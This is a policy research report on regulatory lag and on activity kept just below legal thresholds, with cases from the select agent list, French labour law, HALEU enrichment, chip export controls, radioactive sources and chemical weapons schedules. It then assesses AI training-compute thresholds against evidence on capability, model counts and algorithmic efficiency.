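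CDC merged the SARS proposal into a general revision of the list, which it opened for comment in July 2010 and proposed in detail in October 2011. This time three commenters asked for the virus to be added. The rule took effect in December 2012, almost three and a half years after the first proposal, and gave laboratories new to the program until April 2013 to comply in full.

When CDC wrote the rule, it knew of 119 organisations with the SARS virus, 77 of which were already registered for other select agents. Another 38 outside the program might still have had the virus or its genetic material, and 22 of them were companies. The select agent rules gave federal inspectors no say over how unregistered laboratories stored the virus, though those laboratories were not necessarily careless.

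The two other additions in 2012, Lujo and Chapare, cause haemorrhagic fevers. Lujo had killed 80 per cent of the patients in its one reported outbreak. CDC proposed listing Chapare in August 2009 and Lujo in October 2011, but it held the earlier proposals until the whole package was ready. Both listings took effect on the same day as the SARS listing, more than three years after CDC proposed Chapare and 14 months after it proposed Lujo.

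That package added three agents and removed or excluded 13, after a 2010 executive order had directed HHS to consider shortening the list.

One commenter suggested listing every arenavirus (the family that includes Lujo and Chapare) that causes haemorrhagic fever. CDC refused because these viruses differ in how deadly they are and how easily they spread. It judges them one at a time, so the next one to emerge will need its own rulemaking.

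By contrast, the December 2024 final rule in the Federal Register, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), lists the whole genus of Ebola viruses, and CDC confirmed that any virus classified in it is subject to the rules. A newly found Ebola virus would therefore be covered as soon as scientists placed it in the genus, without a new listing. A relatively harmless member would also be covered until HHS excluded it.

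Listing an agent does not bring every existing sample under control. The proposal that preceded the 2024 rule, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), mentions at least 100 reports since 2003 from organisations that had "discovered" agents they were not registered to hold. Many of the samples had belonged to staff who had left, some carried obsolete names, and a few came from work that ended decades before the rules existed.

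### What made two listings fast

In October 2005, CDC scientists and their colleagues reported reconstructing the influenza virus that killed perhaps 50 million people from 1918 onwards. CDC added the reconstructed virus to the list about two weeks later, in an interim rule that took effect immediately.

On 17 November 2021, CDC also used an interim rule to list chimeric viruses made by adding the SARS virus's virulence factors, the genes that help it cause disease, to the Covid-19 virus. *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) justifies skipping advance notice and comment on the grounds that such experiments had no regulatory oversight. CDC feared a virus that spread like Covid-19 and was as harmful as SARS. Anyone holding one of the listed viruses had 30 days to tell the government and 90 days to register.

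CDC received only three comments. One, from a university, argued that existing guidance already covered these viruses and that the rule would slow research. CDC replied in the final rule of March 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) that guidance has no legal force and that the old rules did not cover single genes or unlisted viruses such as the Covid-19 virus.

The number of holders probably explains more of the difference in speed than the severity of the danger. SARS had killed hundreds of people, but 119 organisations held the virus and many of them stood to lose time or money. The chimeric viruses had harmed nobody, and by September 2022 CDC had received no requests to work with them. It estimated that registration would cost a medium-sized institute about $79,000 in the first year, but nobody had yet had to pay this. The reconstructed 1918 virus was also new and had very few holders. Two cases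 cannot prove the point, but CDC could also have made the legal argument about a lack of oversight in 2003, when the select agent rules did not cover the SARS virus.

CDC issued the interim rule quickly, but the rule gave examples of virulence factors without defining the term. Two commenters asked for a definition, and CDC added one in the final rule. Until then, for more than 15 months, a laboratory had to guess whether a particular gene would make its virus a select agent.

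Officials can also loosen the rules quickly. In 2024 the Department of Agriculture exempted H5 bird flu viruses from its select agent requirements for three years so that more laboratories could study the disease, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024). The department did not need to revise the list, and it still required permits to import the viruses or move them between states.

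CDC partly reversed the exclusion of a weakened vaccine strain of Junín virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever in Argentina. The government excluded the strain in February 2003. In December 2024 CDC confirmed that certain variants of it were more dangerous than the vaccine and were select agents. CDC needed only a notice, not a new rule, because the regulations already covered strains altered in this way. The 22 years between the two dates therefore don't measure lag. Still, before the notice, a laboratory with one of these variants had to work out for itself that the exclusion no longer applied.

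### A two-year review that took almost five

The law requires a review of the lists every two years, but the most recent review to change them became public on 17 March 2020, and its changes took effect on 16 January 2025, four years and ten months later.

A committee of federal experts met seven times between June and December 2020 to consider the comments. CDC then took just over three years to publish a formal proposal, on 30 January 2024. The remaining steps, including two months for public comment, took less than a year. The Covid-19 pandemic probably explains part of the three-year gap, since CDC was also leading much of the federal response.

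The Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, treats the two-year limit as a deadline for starting a review. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) states that the department began this review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, officials can comply with the law however long a review takes. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a compute threshold with a similar delay, revised after four years and ten months, would end up about 200 times too high.

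Controversy does not explain the delay either. The review removed five agents, and the main question was whether to remove three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock. Of the 335 comments that CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of these species. The United States had developed one of them as a weapon in the 1950s, but brucellosis kills only 1 to 2 per cent of untreated patients, rarely spreads between people and can be treated with antibiotics.

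Meanwhile, the listing harmed research. Ranchers and state veterinarians wanted better tests and vaccines for cattle and wildlife, and commenters said that the restrictions discouraged people from entering the field. Opponents of delisting replied that *Brucella* infections were the most common laboratory-acquired infections that clinical laboratories reported. CDC agreed that a small dose could infect someone but considered the disease too mild and treatable to justify the listing.

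The other two agents removed from the list affect agriculture. African horse sickness virus kills many of the horses it infects, but it needs biting insects to spread, which makes it awkward to use as a weapon. *Peronosclerospora philippinensis* causes a disease of maize and is hard to cultivate. Since 2018, the Department of Agriculture has also had to consider whether listing an agent would harm research more than it reduced risk.

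Even a mistake took years to correct. CDC acknowledged that in its previous revision it had inadvertently failed to propose a higher exclusion amount for conotoxins, which are poisons from cone snails. It dated the omission to 2017, and the correction took effect in 2025.

CDC had also asked in 2020 whether to add four hantaviruses, including Sin Nombre virus, which people in the United States catch from mice. It decided not to because the viruses seldom or never spread between people and are hard to grow in a laboratory. All nine commenters on the 2024 proposal agreed. As with neptunium, regulators considered the danger and chose not to list the viruses, so their absence is poor evidence that the list was slow to change.

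One commenter asked why H2N2 influenza, which caused the 1957 pandemic, was not a select agent. CDC replied only that it weighs additions against set criteria and would continue its reviews. H2N2 stopped circulating in people in 1968, so most people alive today have no immunity from past infection. CDC had made a similar argument for listing SARS in 2012, although influenza, unlike SARS, can be treated with antiviral drugs.

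### Rules defined by property or by experiment

Another commenter told CDC that no list could keep up with engineered, accidental and unknown threats, and asked for a program based on risk. CDC answered that the law requires it to keep a list. CDC could add tiers to the list, but replacing it would take an act of Congress.

Canada changed the trigger with its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, whose licensing rules took effect in December 2015. The Act sorts pathogens into risk groups. Group 2 pathogens pose a moderate risk to an individual and a low risk to public health. Group 3 pathogens are likely to cause serious disease but unlikely to spread widely, and Group 4 pathogens are likely to do both. The Act lists examples, but it also covers any unlisted pathogen that meets the description of one of these groups.

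The hypothetical laboratory with the unlisted bat virus would probably need a licence in Canada. Its managers would have to assess from early evidence how severe the disease might be and how easily the virus could spread. Nobody has to wait for the virus to be listed, but the judgement moves from the government to the holder, who may get it wrong or choose the answer that suits them. The Act also covers a lot of ordinary work that the American program does not, since Group 2 includes common bacteria such as *Salmonella*.

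Canada still uses lists in part. The Act covers a toxin only if its schedules name it. The broad definition determines who needs a licence, but the strictest requirement, a security clearance for staff, applies only to a specified set of pathogens and toxins.

The United States has tried to regulate by type of experiment, mainly through conditions on federal funding. In late 2011 the public learned that two research groups had made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. The government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern" in March 2012. It applied to work with 15 named agents and toxins that could have any of seven effects, such as making an agent more harmful or helping it to resist treatment. Because work had to involve a listed agent or toxin, the policy did not cover research on an unlisted virus, even if the likely effect was the same.

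The government published a broader version in May 2024 that covered every select agent and many other pathogens. It also added a category for research that could create or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If the imagined laboratory received federal money, it could have faced extra review under that category before trying to make its bat virus more transmissible. Only storing the virus would not have triggered the review.

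The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until that was done. It defines this research by seven outcomes. One is recreating an extinct agent, so a definition of this kind would have covered the reconstruction of the 1918 virus in advance.

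The science office missed its deadline in September 2025. Until a replacement takes effect, federally funded laboratories must follow the suspension and any conditions their funding agency sets. The order does not itself stop privately funded work.

The government could write the 2012 policy within months because conditions on its own grants do not have to go through the full rulemaking process. For the same reason, a president could set aside the policy that replaced it in a day. The select agent list takes longer to change, but laboratories could still rely on it in May 2025 to know which agents required registration.

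## Documented cases of activity kept just below a line

When a limit takes years to change, people have time to plan around it. The best-documented cases come from outside AI development. Some involve lawful design, in which a company openly chooses a size or specification that a rule does not cover. Others involve evasion, in which someone secretly obtains a controlled item or makes a banned one.

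| Line | What people did | Official answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| French labour law: 50 employees | Firms stayed at 49 or reported 49 | A 2019 law gave growing firms five years' grace from many duties | 73 years after France set the line |
| Uranium fuel: 20% enrichment | Reactor designers chose 19.75% | Line unchanged; stronger security proposed in 2026 | 47 years after the NRC adopted the line |
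| US chip exports: data rate of 600 gigabytes a second | Nvidia sold chips running at 400 | Commerce Department dropped the data-rate test | 12 months |
| US chip exports: performance score of 2,400 | Nvidia sold a chip scoring 2,368 | Commerce Department required a licence for it | 18 months |
| Radioactive sources: category 2 quantity | Undercover investigators bought category 3 quantities | Draft rule failed on a tied vote | No rule nearly ten years after the first recommendation |
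| Chemical weapons treaty: lists of chemicals | A state reportedly developed unlisted nerve agents | Treaty members added them to the lists | 27 years after the first public reports |

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured avoidance in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Among other things, the firm must then share profits with its staff and draw up a formal plan before large redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (*American Economic Review*, 2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. In 2000, more than twice as many manufacturing firms had 49 employees as had 50.

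Some firms will have 49 employees by chance, so the evidence has to come from the whole distribution of firm sizes. Without the law, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, so the excess at 49 and the shortage just above it show how many firms the law has moved. Garicano and his colleagues used the size of this distortion to estimate that the rules cost employers the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

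Some of the clustering at 49 employees may exist only on paper. In 2022, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared firms' declarations with social security records and concluded that many firms claiming 49 employees had more. Declarations alone don't show whether a firm legally stayed below the threshold by not hiring a fiftieth worker, or hired the worker and evaded the law by reporting 49. Telling the two apart requires a second, independent record.

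France has had the 50-employee line since 1946, when it lowered the size at which a firm needed a works council. In 2019 Parliament kept the line at 50 but made many of the duties apply only after a firm has been above it for five years in a row. This delay gives firms less reason to stay below the line.

### Reactor fuel at 19.75 per cent

Many new reactor designs need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent, well above ordinary reactor fuel. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report in *Science* that most designers favour 19.75 per cent, just below the 20 per cent line. Designers go that high mainly because more uranium-235 makes almost every engineering problem easier, and only the legal and political consequences of reaching 20 per cent stop them from going higher.

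The choice is legal and public, and governments pay for it. Congress has made billions of dollars available for HALEU and the reactors that use it. Federal departments fund more than ten reactor concepts that would each contain hundreds or thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

Enriching uranium to 19.75 per cent instead of 20 makes a large difference under the NRC's quantity categories. A site reaches the top category with 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. A reactor site with five tonnes at 19.75 per cent, 200 times as much, stays in the middle category, and so would a site with fifty tonnes.

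Kemp and colleagues argue that the line is too high and that a bomb-maker could use uranium enriched to well below it. They recommend limiting the enrichment of power reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 per cent, or giving large quantities above that level the same protection as weapon-usable material. The group includes Richard Garwin, a former official adviser on nuclear weapons design, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists.

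According to their account, the 20 per cent line was looser than the science behind it from early on. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, concluded that uranium enriched to below 10 per cent was not usable in weapons in any quantity, but that between 10 and 20 per cent its usability depended on the amount. The commission therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 per cent only in small amounts. Its later security rules for domestic users exempted everything below 20 per cent, and in 1979 the NRC adopted 20 per cent as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium in its security rule.

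Kemp and colleagues cannot say why the condition on quantity disappeared, because the details are classified. They suggest that it seemed unimportant at the time, since only research reactors used HALEU, in small amounts, and officials expected plutonium to become the main civilian fuel. If so, the 20 per cent limit was a tolerable proxy while there was little HALEU to steal, and became a worse one when industry planned to use it by the tonne.

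Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, call the argument unconvincing in several respects. They want regulators to set the maximum enrichment by weighing the risk of proliferation against the benefits of the technology, and think a lower maximum would do real damage to reactor development. The American Nuclear Society (2024) also objected in an open letter to the journal. Both replies concern where the line should be, and neither disputes that designers chose 19.75 per cent because the line is at 20.

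In January 2025, seven months after the *Science* article, the administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), Jill Hruby, replied in the same journal (NNSA, 2025). NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons. Hruby announced plans to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that she listed enrichment as one of several factors in the risk, along with the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel. IPFM, the International Panel on Fissile Materials, is not neutral on this question, since one of its founders co-wrote the *Science* article.

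The National Academies do not appear to have published such a report by early December 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined HALEU in August 2026, but its report, *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), deals with supply and demand, and found that supply might fall short in the near term.

*Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) considers how much HALEU should count as top-category material. The NRC's June 2026 security proposal would give this fuel more protection, but the eCFR that month still set the line at 20 per cent enrichment.

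### Nvidia's chips for China

The US Commerce Department has responded much faster to products designed to fall just below a limit. In October 2022 it began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and normally refused them. The rule covered only chips that exceeded a certain processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together, so the data rate was a proxy for how useful a chip would be in a large cluster.

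Nvidia's A100 had a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month of the rules' release, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a data rate of 400. In 2023 it offered a similarly modified version of the newer H100, called the H800. Nvidia announced both chips and correctly said that they complied with the rules.

The slower connections inconvenienced Chinese developers but did not stop them, because the threshold restricted the feature that engineers could most easily do without. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software that used the limited data rate more efficiently. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time.

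Commerce revised the rule in October 2023, a year after issuing it. It dropped the data rate as a criterion and scored each chip by its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The A800, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the new main threshold of 4,800. A second threshold of 2,400 applied to less powerful chips, with further conditions on how densely the computing power was packed.

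Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3 per cent below the second line, and it also passed the density conditions. Its memory was faster than the H100's, and faster memory helps a finished model answer users' questions, so the H20 was much better at running models than its score suggested. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned that if companies redesigned chips around a line to enable AI work, she would control them the next day. The government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence only in April 2025, under another administration. Officials did this by letter, referring to the chip's memory and connection speeds, neither of which the score measures. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and commitments to suppliers.

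The government has since loosened the limits. It agreed in summer 2025 to license the H20 again, and in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores more than six times as high. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. The administration made both decisions because it had changed its mind about what China should have, not because of a flaw in the measure.

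Chinese developers could also get round the limits without a special chip by renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China, because the export rules applied to shipments. On 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls, Commerce issued an interim rule to close this gap.

According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling of restricted chips, which is illegal even though renting them was lawful. Commerce added the company and six others in Southeast Asia to its trade blacklist on 23 November. Smuggling is a separate matter from Nvidia's chip designs, but both weaken the same controls.

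### Radioactive sources bought by investigators

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use sealed radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities of these materials from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The NRC's strictest security rules cover categories 1 and 2. A category 3 source still requires a licence, but its buyer faces fewer checks.

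GAO investigators have repeatedly tested the checks on licence applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test in which they set up three fictitious companies, each of which applied for a category 3 licence for a quantity "only slightly below the threshold for category 2". Officials refused two of the companies after visiting them. The third got a licence, and the investigators then secured sellers' commitments for several category 3 quantities that together amounted to category 2.

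GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators used a fraudulent licence to buy a category 3 quantity of radioactive material from each of two sellers, and that similar purchases from more than one seller could add up to a category 2 quantity. The investigators refused the deliveries, and the material was returned safely.

These tests show that evasion was possible at particular moments. They are poor evidence of how often anyone else has tried it, because the buyers were government employees looking for weaknesses. They also show that the checks applied to each purchase separately. The fractions rule for special nuclear material adds up everything a holder may have at a site, but no seller of category 3 sources had to find out what the buyer had ordered elsewhere.

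Lawful users could also hold enough material in total to reach category 2 while still being regulated below it. In 2014 GAO found oil and gas service companies keeping several category 3 sources in one storage area. Together the sources reached category 1 or 2, but each was in its own locked container, and the NRC counts sources together only if a thief could reach them by breaking through a single barrier. Nothing suggests that the companies chose separate containers to escape the rules. The NRC reviewed its definition of aggregated sources in 2016 and kept it.

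According to GAO, NRC staff responded to the 2016 test by advising in August 2017 against tracking category 3 sources in the national database and against making sellers verify buyers' licences with the regulator, because they judged that the risk did not justify the cost. The NRC tightened its guidance on visits to unknown applicants in January 2019. In December 2021 the commissioners overruled their staff on verification and asked for a rule, which the staff drafted a year later. After the 2022 purchases the NRC said it expected new verification rules by late 2023. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two, with one seat empty, and the draft lapsed.

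The disagreement is partly about what the categories should measure. The NRC considers deaths and severe injuries from radiation, which are unlikely even if someone spreads a large source with explosives. GAO, like the NNSA, also counts the cost of evacuating and cleaning up part of a city. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, estimated that cost at $24 billion to $30 billion for an attack with a category 1 or category 3 quantity. By that measure, the line between categories 2 and 3 separates materials that could do similar damage. In 2019, a leak of a smaller, category 4 quantity at a Seattle hospital building cost an estimated $156 million.

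GAO estimates that tracking category 3 sources and licences would cost about $27 million over ten years. If an attack caused $24 billion in damage, tracking would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one such attack in those ten years by a little more than 0.1 percentage points. The NRC estimated only the costs in its analysis. It says its existing rules keep material of every category secure, and points to a notice it had sent reminding licence holders to verify a buyer's licence before any transfer.

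The NRC had not changed its position by March 2026. It had also postponed work on licences that are harder to forge, and expected to finish testing them in early 2027. Its two relevant proposals of 2026 contain no new check on category 3 purchases among their main provisions:

- The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), published in April, would loosen security above the line. It would end the weekly check that category 2 sources are still there, end ten-yearly background reinvestigations of staff, and require refresher training every three years instead of every year. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which follows the agency's rulemaking, gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date of the final rule.
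- In May the NRC (2026) proposed letting some users, such as owners of portable gauges, register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the rules instead of applying for an individual licence.

If the April proposal becomes final, it will relax the security requirements for category 2, bringing them closer to those for category 3 and reducing the advantage of staying in category 3.

### Nerve agents outside the schedules

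The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans every toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon. It also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that members must declare and open to inspection. An unlisted nerve agent is therefore just as illegal as a listed one, but inspectors have no routine reason to look for it.

In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons programme, told the press that the programme had secretly developed a new group of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Russia prosecuted him for revealing state secrets and then dropped the case. He and others have reported that one aim of the work was to get round the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments were then negotiating. This is hard to establish because the work began in the 1970s and negotiators settled the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals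 only in 1992. Russia denies that it had such a programme.

The treaty's members left the agents off the schedules for more than two decades. Some governments may have preferred this, since listing a secret weapon means describing it in public. The members acted after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with one of the agents. A woman who later came into contact with the poison died. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions to the strictest schedule that October. Treaty members adopted them, along with a Russian proposal, in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty came into force.

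The new entries also left a gap. In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned. That October, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, reported that the substance resembled the newly listed agents but was not on the schedules. The treaty's general ban still covered it, but a licensing system that relies only on a list, such as the select agent rules, would not have.

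### Training runs just below a compute threshold

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any AI developer has cut a training run to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. No company has said it did this, and no regulator, journalist or former employee appears to have shown that one did.

The closest thing to a documented case is a tool that tracks compute against a different threshold. humanxai (2026), a website and a weak source on this point, describes an Amazon toolkit that counts the compute used in fine-tuning and warns a team before it reaches the EU's limit for modifying somebody else's model, which is one-third of the original training compute. If the original training compute is undocumented, the site gives a default limit of 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which a cluster of 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would reach in about 60 days. A team could use the warning to stop early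 or to prepare its paperwork, so the toolkit's existence does not show that teams stay below the limit.

Developers have had little time or reason to avoid the compute thresholds. The European duties have applied only since August 2025 and the Californian ones since January 2026. Nvidia stood to lose its sales in China if its chips were above the line, whereas passing 10^26 FLOP in California mainly brings paperwork. Under the avoidance formula set out earlier, a duty this light would tempt only developers whose planned runs were barely over the threshold to stay under it. Companies that dislike the European threshold can instead lobby for a higher one.

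Companies could also avoid a threshold without being noticed. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how to estimate training compute from the hardware used and the size of the model. It also discusses the difficulty of verifying the runs that companies declare and finding those they don't. Even a verified total would not show why a run ended. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for an earlier model, but a company may have commercial reasons for a smaller run.

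The French method could in principle detect developers avoiding 10^26, since a count of models by training compute should then show more models than expected just below that line and fewer just above it. But the French study drew on records of a whole country's firms, and only a few dozen models are anywhere near 10^26. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can also easily be wrong by a factor of two, whereas employers know exactly how many people they employ. An error of that size would scatter a cluster of models at 9.5×10^25 from about 5×10^25 to 1.9×10^26, on both sides of the line.

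Regulators could make the test much more precise by collecting exact compute totals from companies, including those that finish below the threshold. Currently, no American state has a record of a run that stops at 9.9×10^25 operations, whether or not its developer always planned to stop there.

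## Measurements of training compute against capability

Whether it matters that a developer stopped at 9.9×10^25 operations depends on how well training compute predicts what a model can do. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of more than 3,000 AI models and estimates the training compute of many of them.

### How well compute predicts test scores

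Some developers publish a model's size and the amount of training data, which is enough to calculate its training compute fairly precisely. Others publish only test results. For these, Epoch AI works backwards. It takes models with known compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each test, and reads off how much compute usually goes with a given score. To check the method, its researchers left out models whose compute they already knew and estimated it from the scores alone. Four of the results:

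| Model | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

Epoch set out to estimate training compute, but its figures can also be used to test compute as a proxy for capability. The models it checked ranged from 7.2×10^23 to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, a fifty-fold spread, so the relationship between compute and capability is clear despite an average error of a factor of 2.2. A model trained with ten times as much compute as another is usually more capable, but compute is much less useful for ranking two models just above and below a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used less compute than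 the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, yet it scored like a typical model trained with 1.5 times the threshold.

The relationship is this close only among models of similar efficiency. Epoch restricted the comparison to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because better methods let newer models score higher with the same compute. The relationship is looser across several years. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest training runs grew much faster. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 used 5×10^26, about 24 times as much. Large models were also not reliably the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the largest of its time but did not clearly outperform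 its leading competitors.

### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch's June 2025 tally lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. It gives no compute estimate for eight of them and includes them based on the developer's resources and the quality of the results. Twelve of the other 25 have estimates between 1.0 and 2.2×10^25 FLOP, close enough to the threshold that an error of the usual size could mean the model is actually below it, although for some of them the developer published enough detail to make the estimate reliable. Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out.

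Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, are the only models on the list with estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5×10^25.

No newer count of this kind appears to be public, so there are only forecasts for 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, starts from the total compute available for AI, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year. It assigns 40 per cent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. Since 2017, models ten times as large have together received about ten times as much compute, and the paper divides the training share among model sizes in the same proportions. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

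| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar numbers by a different method, which starts from investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. Its central projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is highly uncertain, ranging from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

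Kumar and Manning checked their model against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its intervals. This is limited support, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023. Epoch's count of 33 models in mid-2025 is a slightly better test because it came after that period, and it is consistent with a forecast of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025.

The number of models above a lower threshold has already grown this way. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that probably belong on the list. A law that set its threshold at that level in 2017 would have covered two models at first and well over a hundred seven years later.

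A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the licensing workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. They add that this is an advantage only if a model's danger depends on how close it is to the frontier rather than on its absolute ability.

Both forecasts predict the number of models better than the number of legal duties. They leave out fine-tuned versions, some of which the EU would treat as new models, and they include Chinese models that may never be offered in Europe or the United States.

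### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

The calculations of how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date assumed that better methods divide the compute needed for an ability by about 3 every year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, takes this figure from Ho and colleagues (2024), who measured how much compute language models needed to reach a fixed accuracy in predicting text. More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch put the factor at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, put it at 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in compute a later developer needs to match an existing model.

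These differences matter a great deal for a threshold. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly factor | Compute needed after one year (FLOP) | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7×10^25 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3×10^24 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7×10^24 | 7 months |

At a factor of 1, the bottom of Epoch's range, the threshold would never go out of date.

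Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, and their data ended in 2023. Since late 2024, developers have made large gains with reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. That training improves answers to hard questions but not necessarily text prediction, so a measure based on prediction would miss most of the gain.

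Catch-up progress should also be faster than progress at the frontier, because the first company to reach a capability has to discover how, while later companies can use published methods and train on the outputs of the model they want to match. Later companies also know in advance that the goal is achievable.

Errors in the compute estimates could account for much of the remaining spread. To measure the yearly factor, a researcher compares two models of equal ability and divides one compute figure by the other. If each figure can be wrong by a factor of 2.2, errors in opposite directions can make the result wrong by a factor of 2.2² ≈ 4.8. A true factor of 6 for models a year apart could then be measured as anywhere from 1.2 to 29.

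The catch-up figure is the relevant one for a licensing trigger when an ability remains dangerous after many developers have it. In that case, the factor of 3 used earlier is too low, and a threshold reviewed once a year could be off by a factor of 16 or more at each review.

A strict threshold would probably not slow progress in pre-training methods much. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements in these methods that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and also about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no compute. By this measure, much of the research that makes a threshold obsolete could continue far below it, even under the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose for unregistered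 clusters.

Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale, and he could not include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. The compute used in these experiments is also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical improvement will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a compute cap might then slow research.

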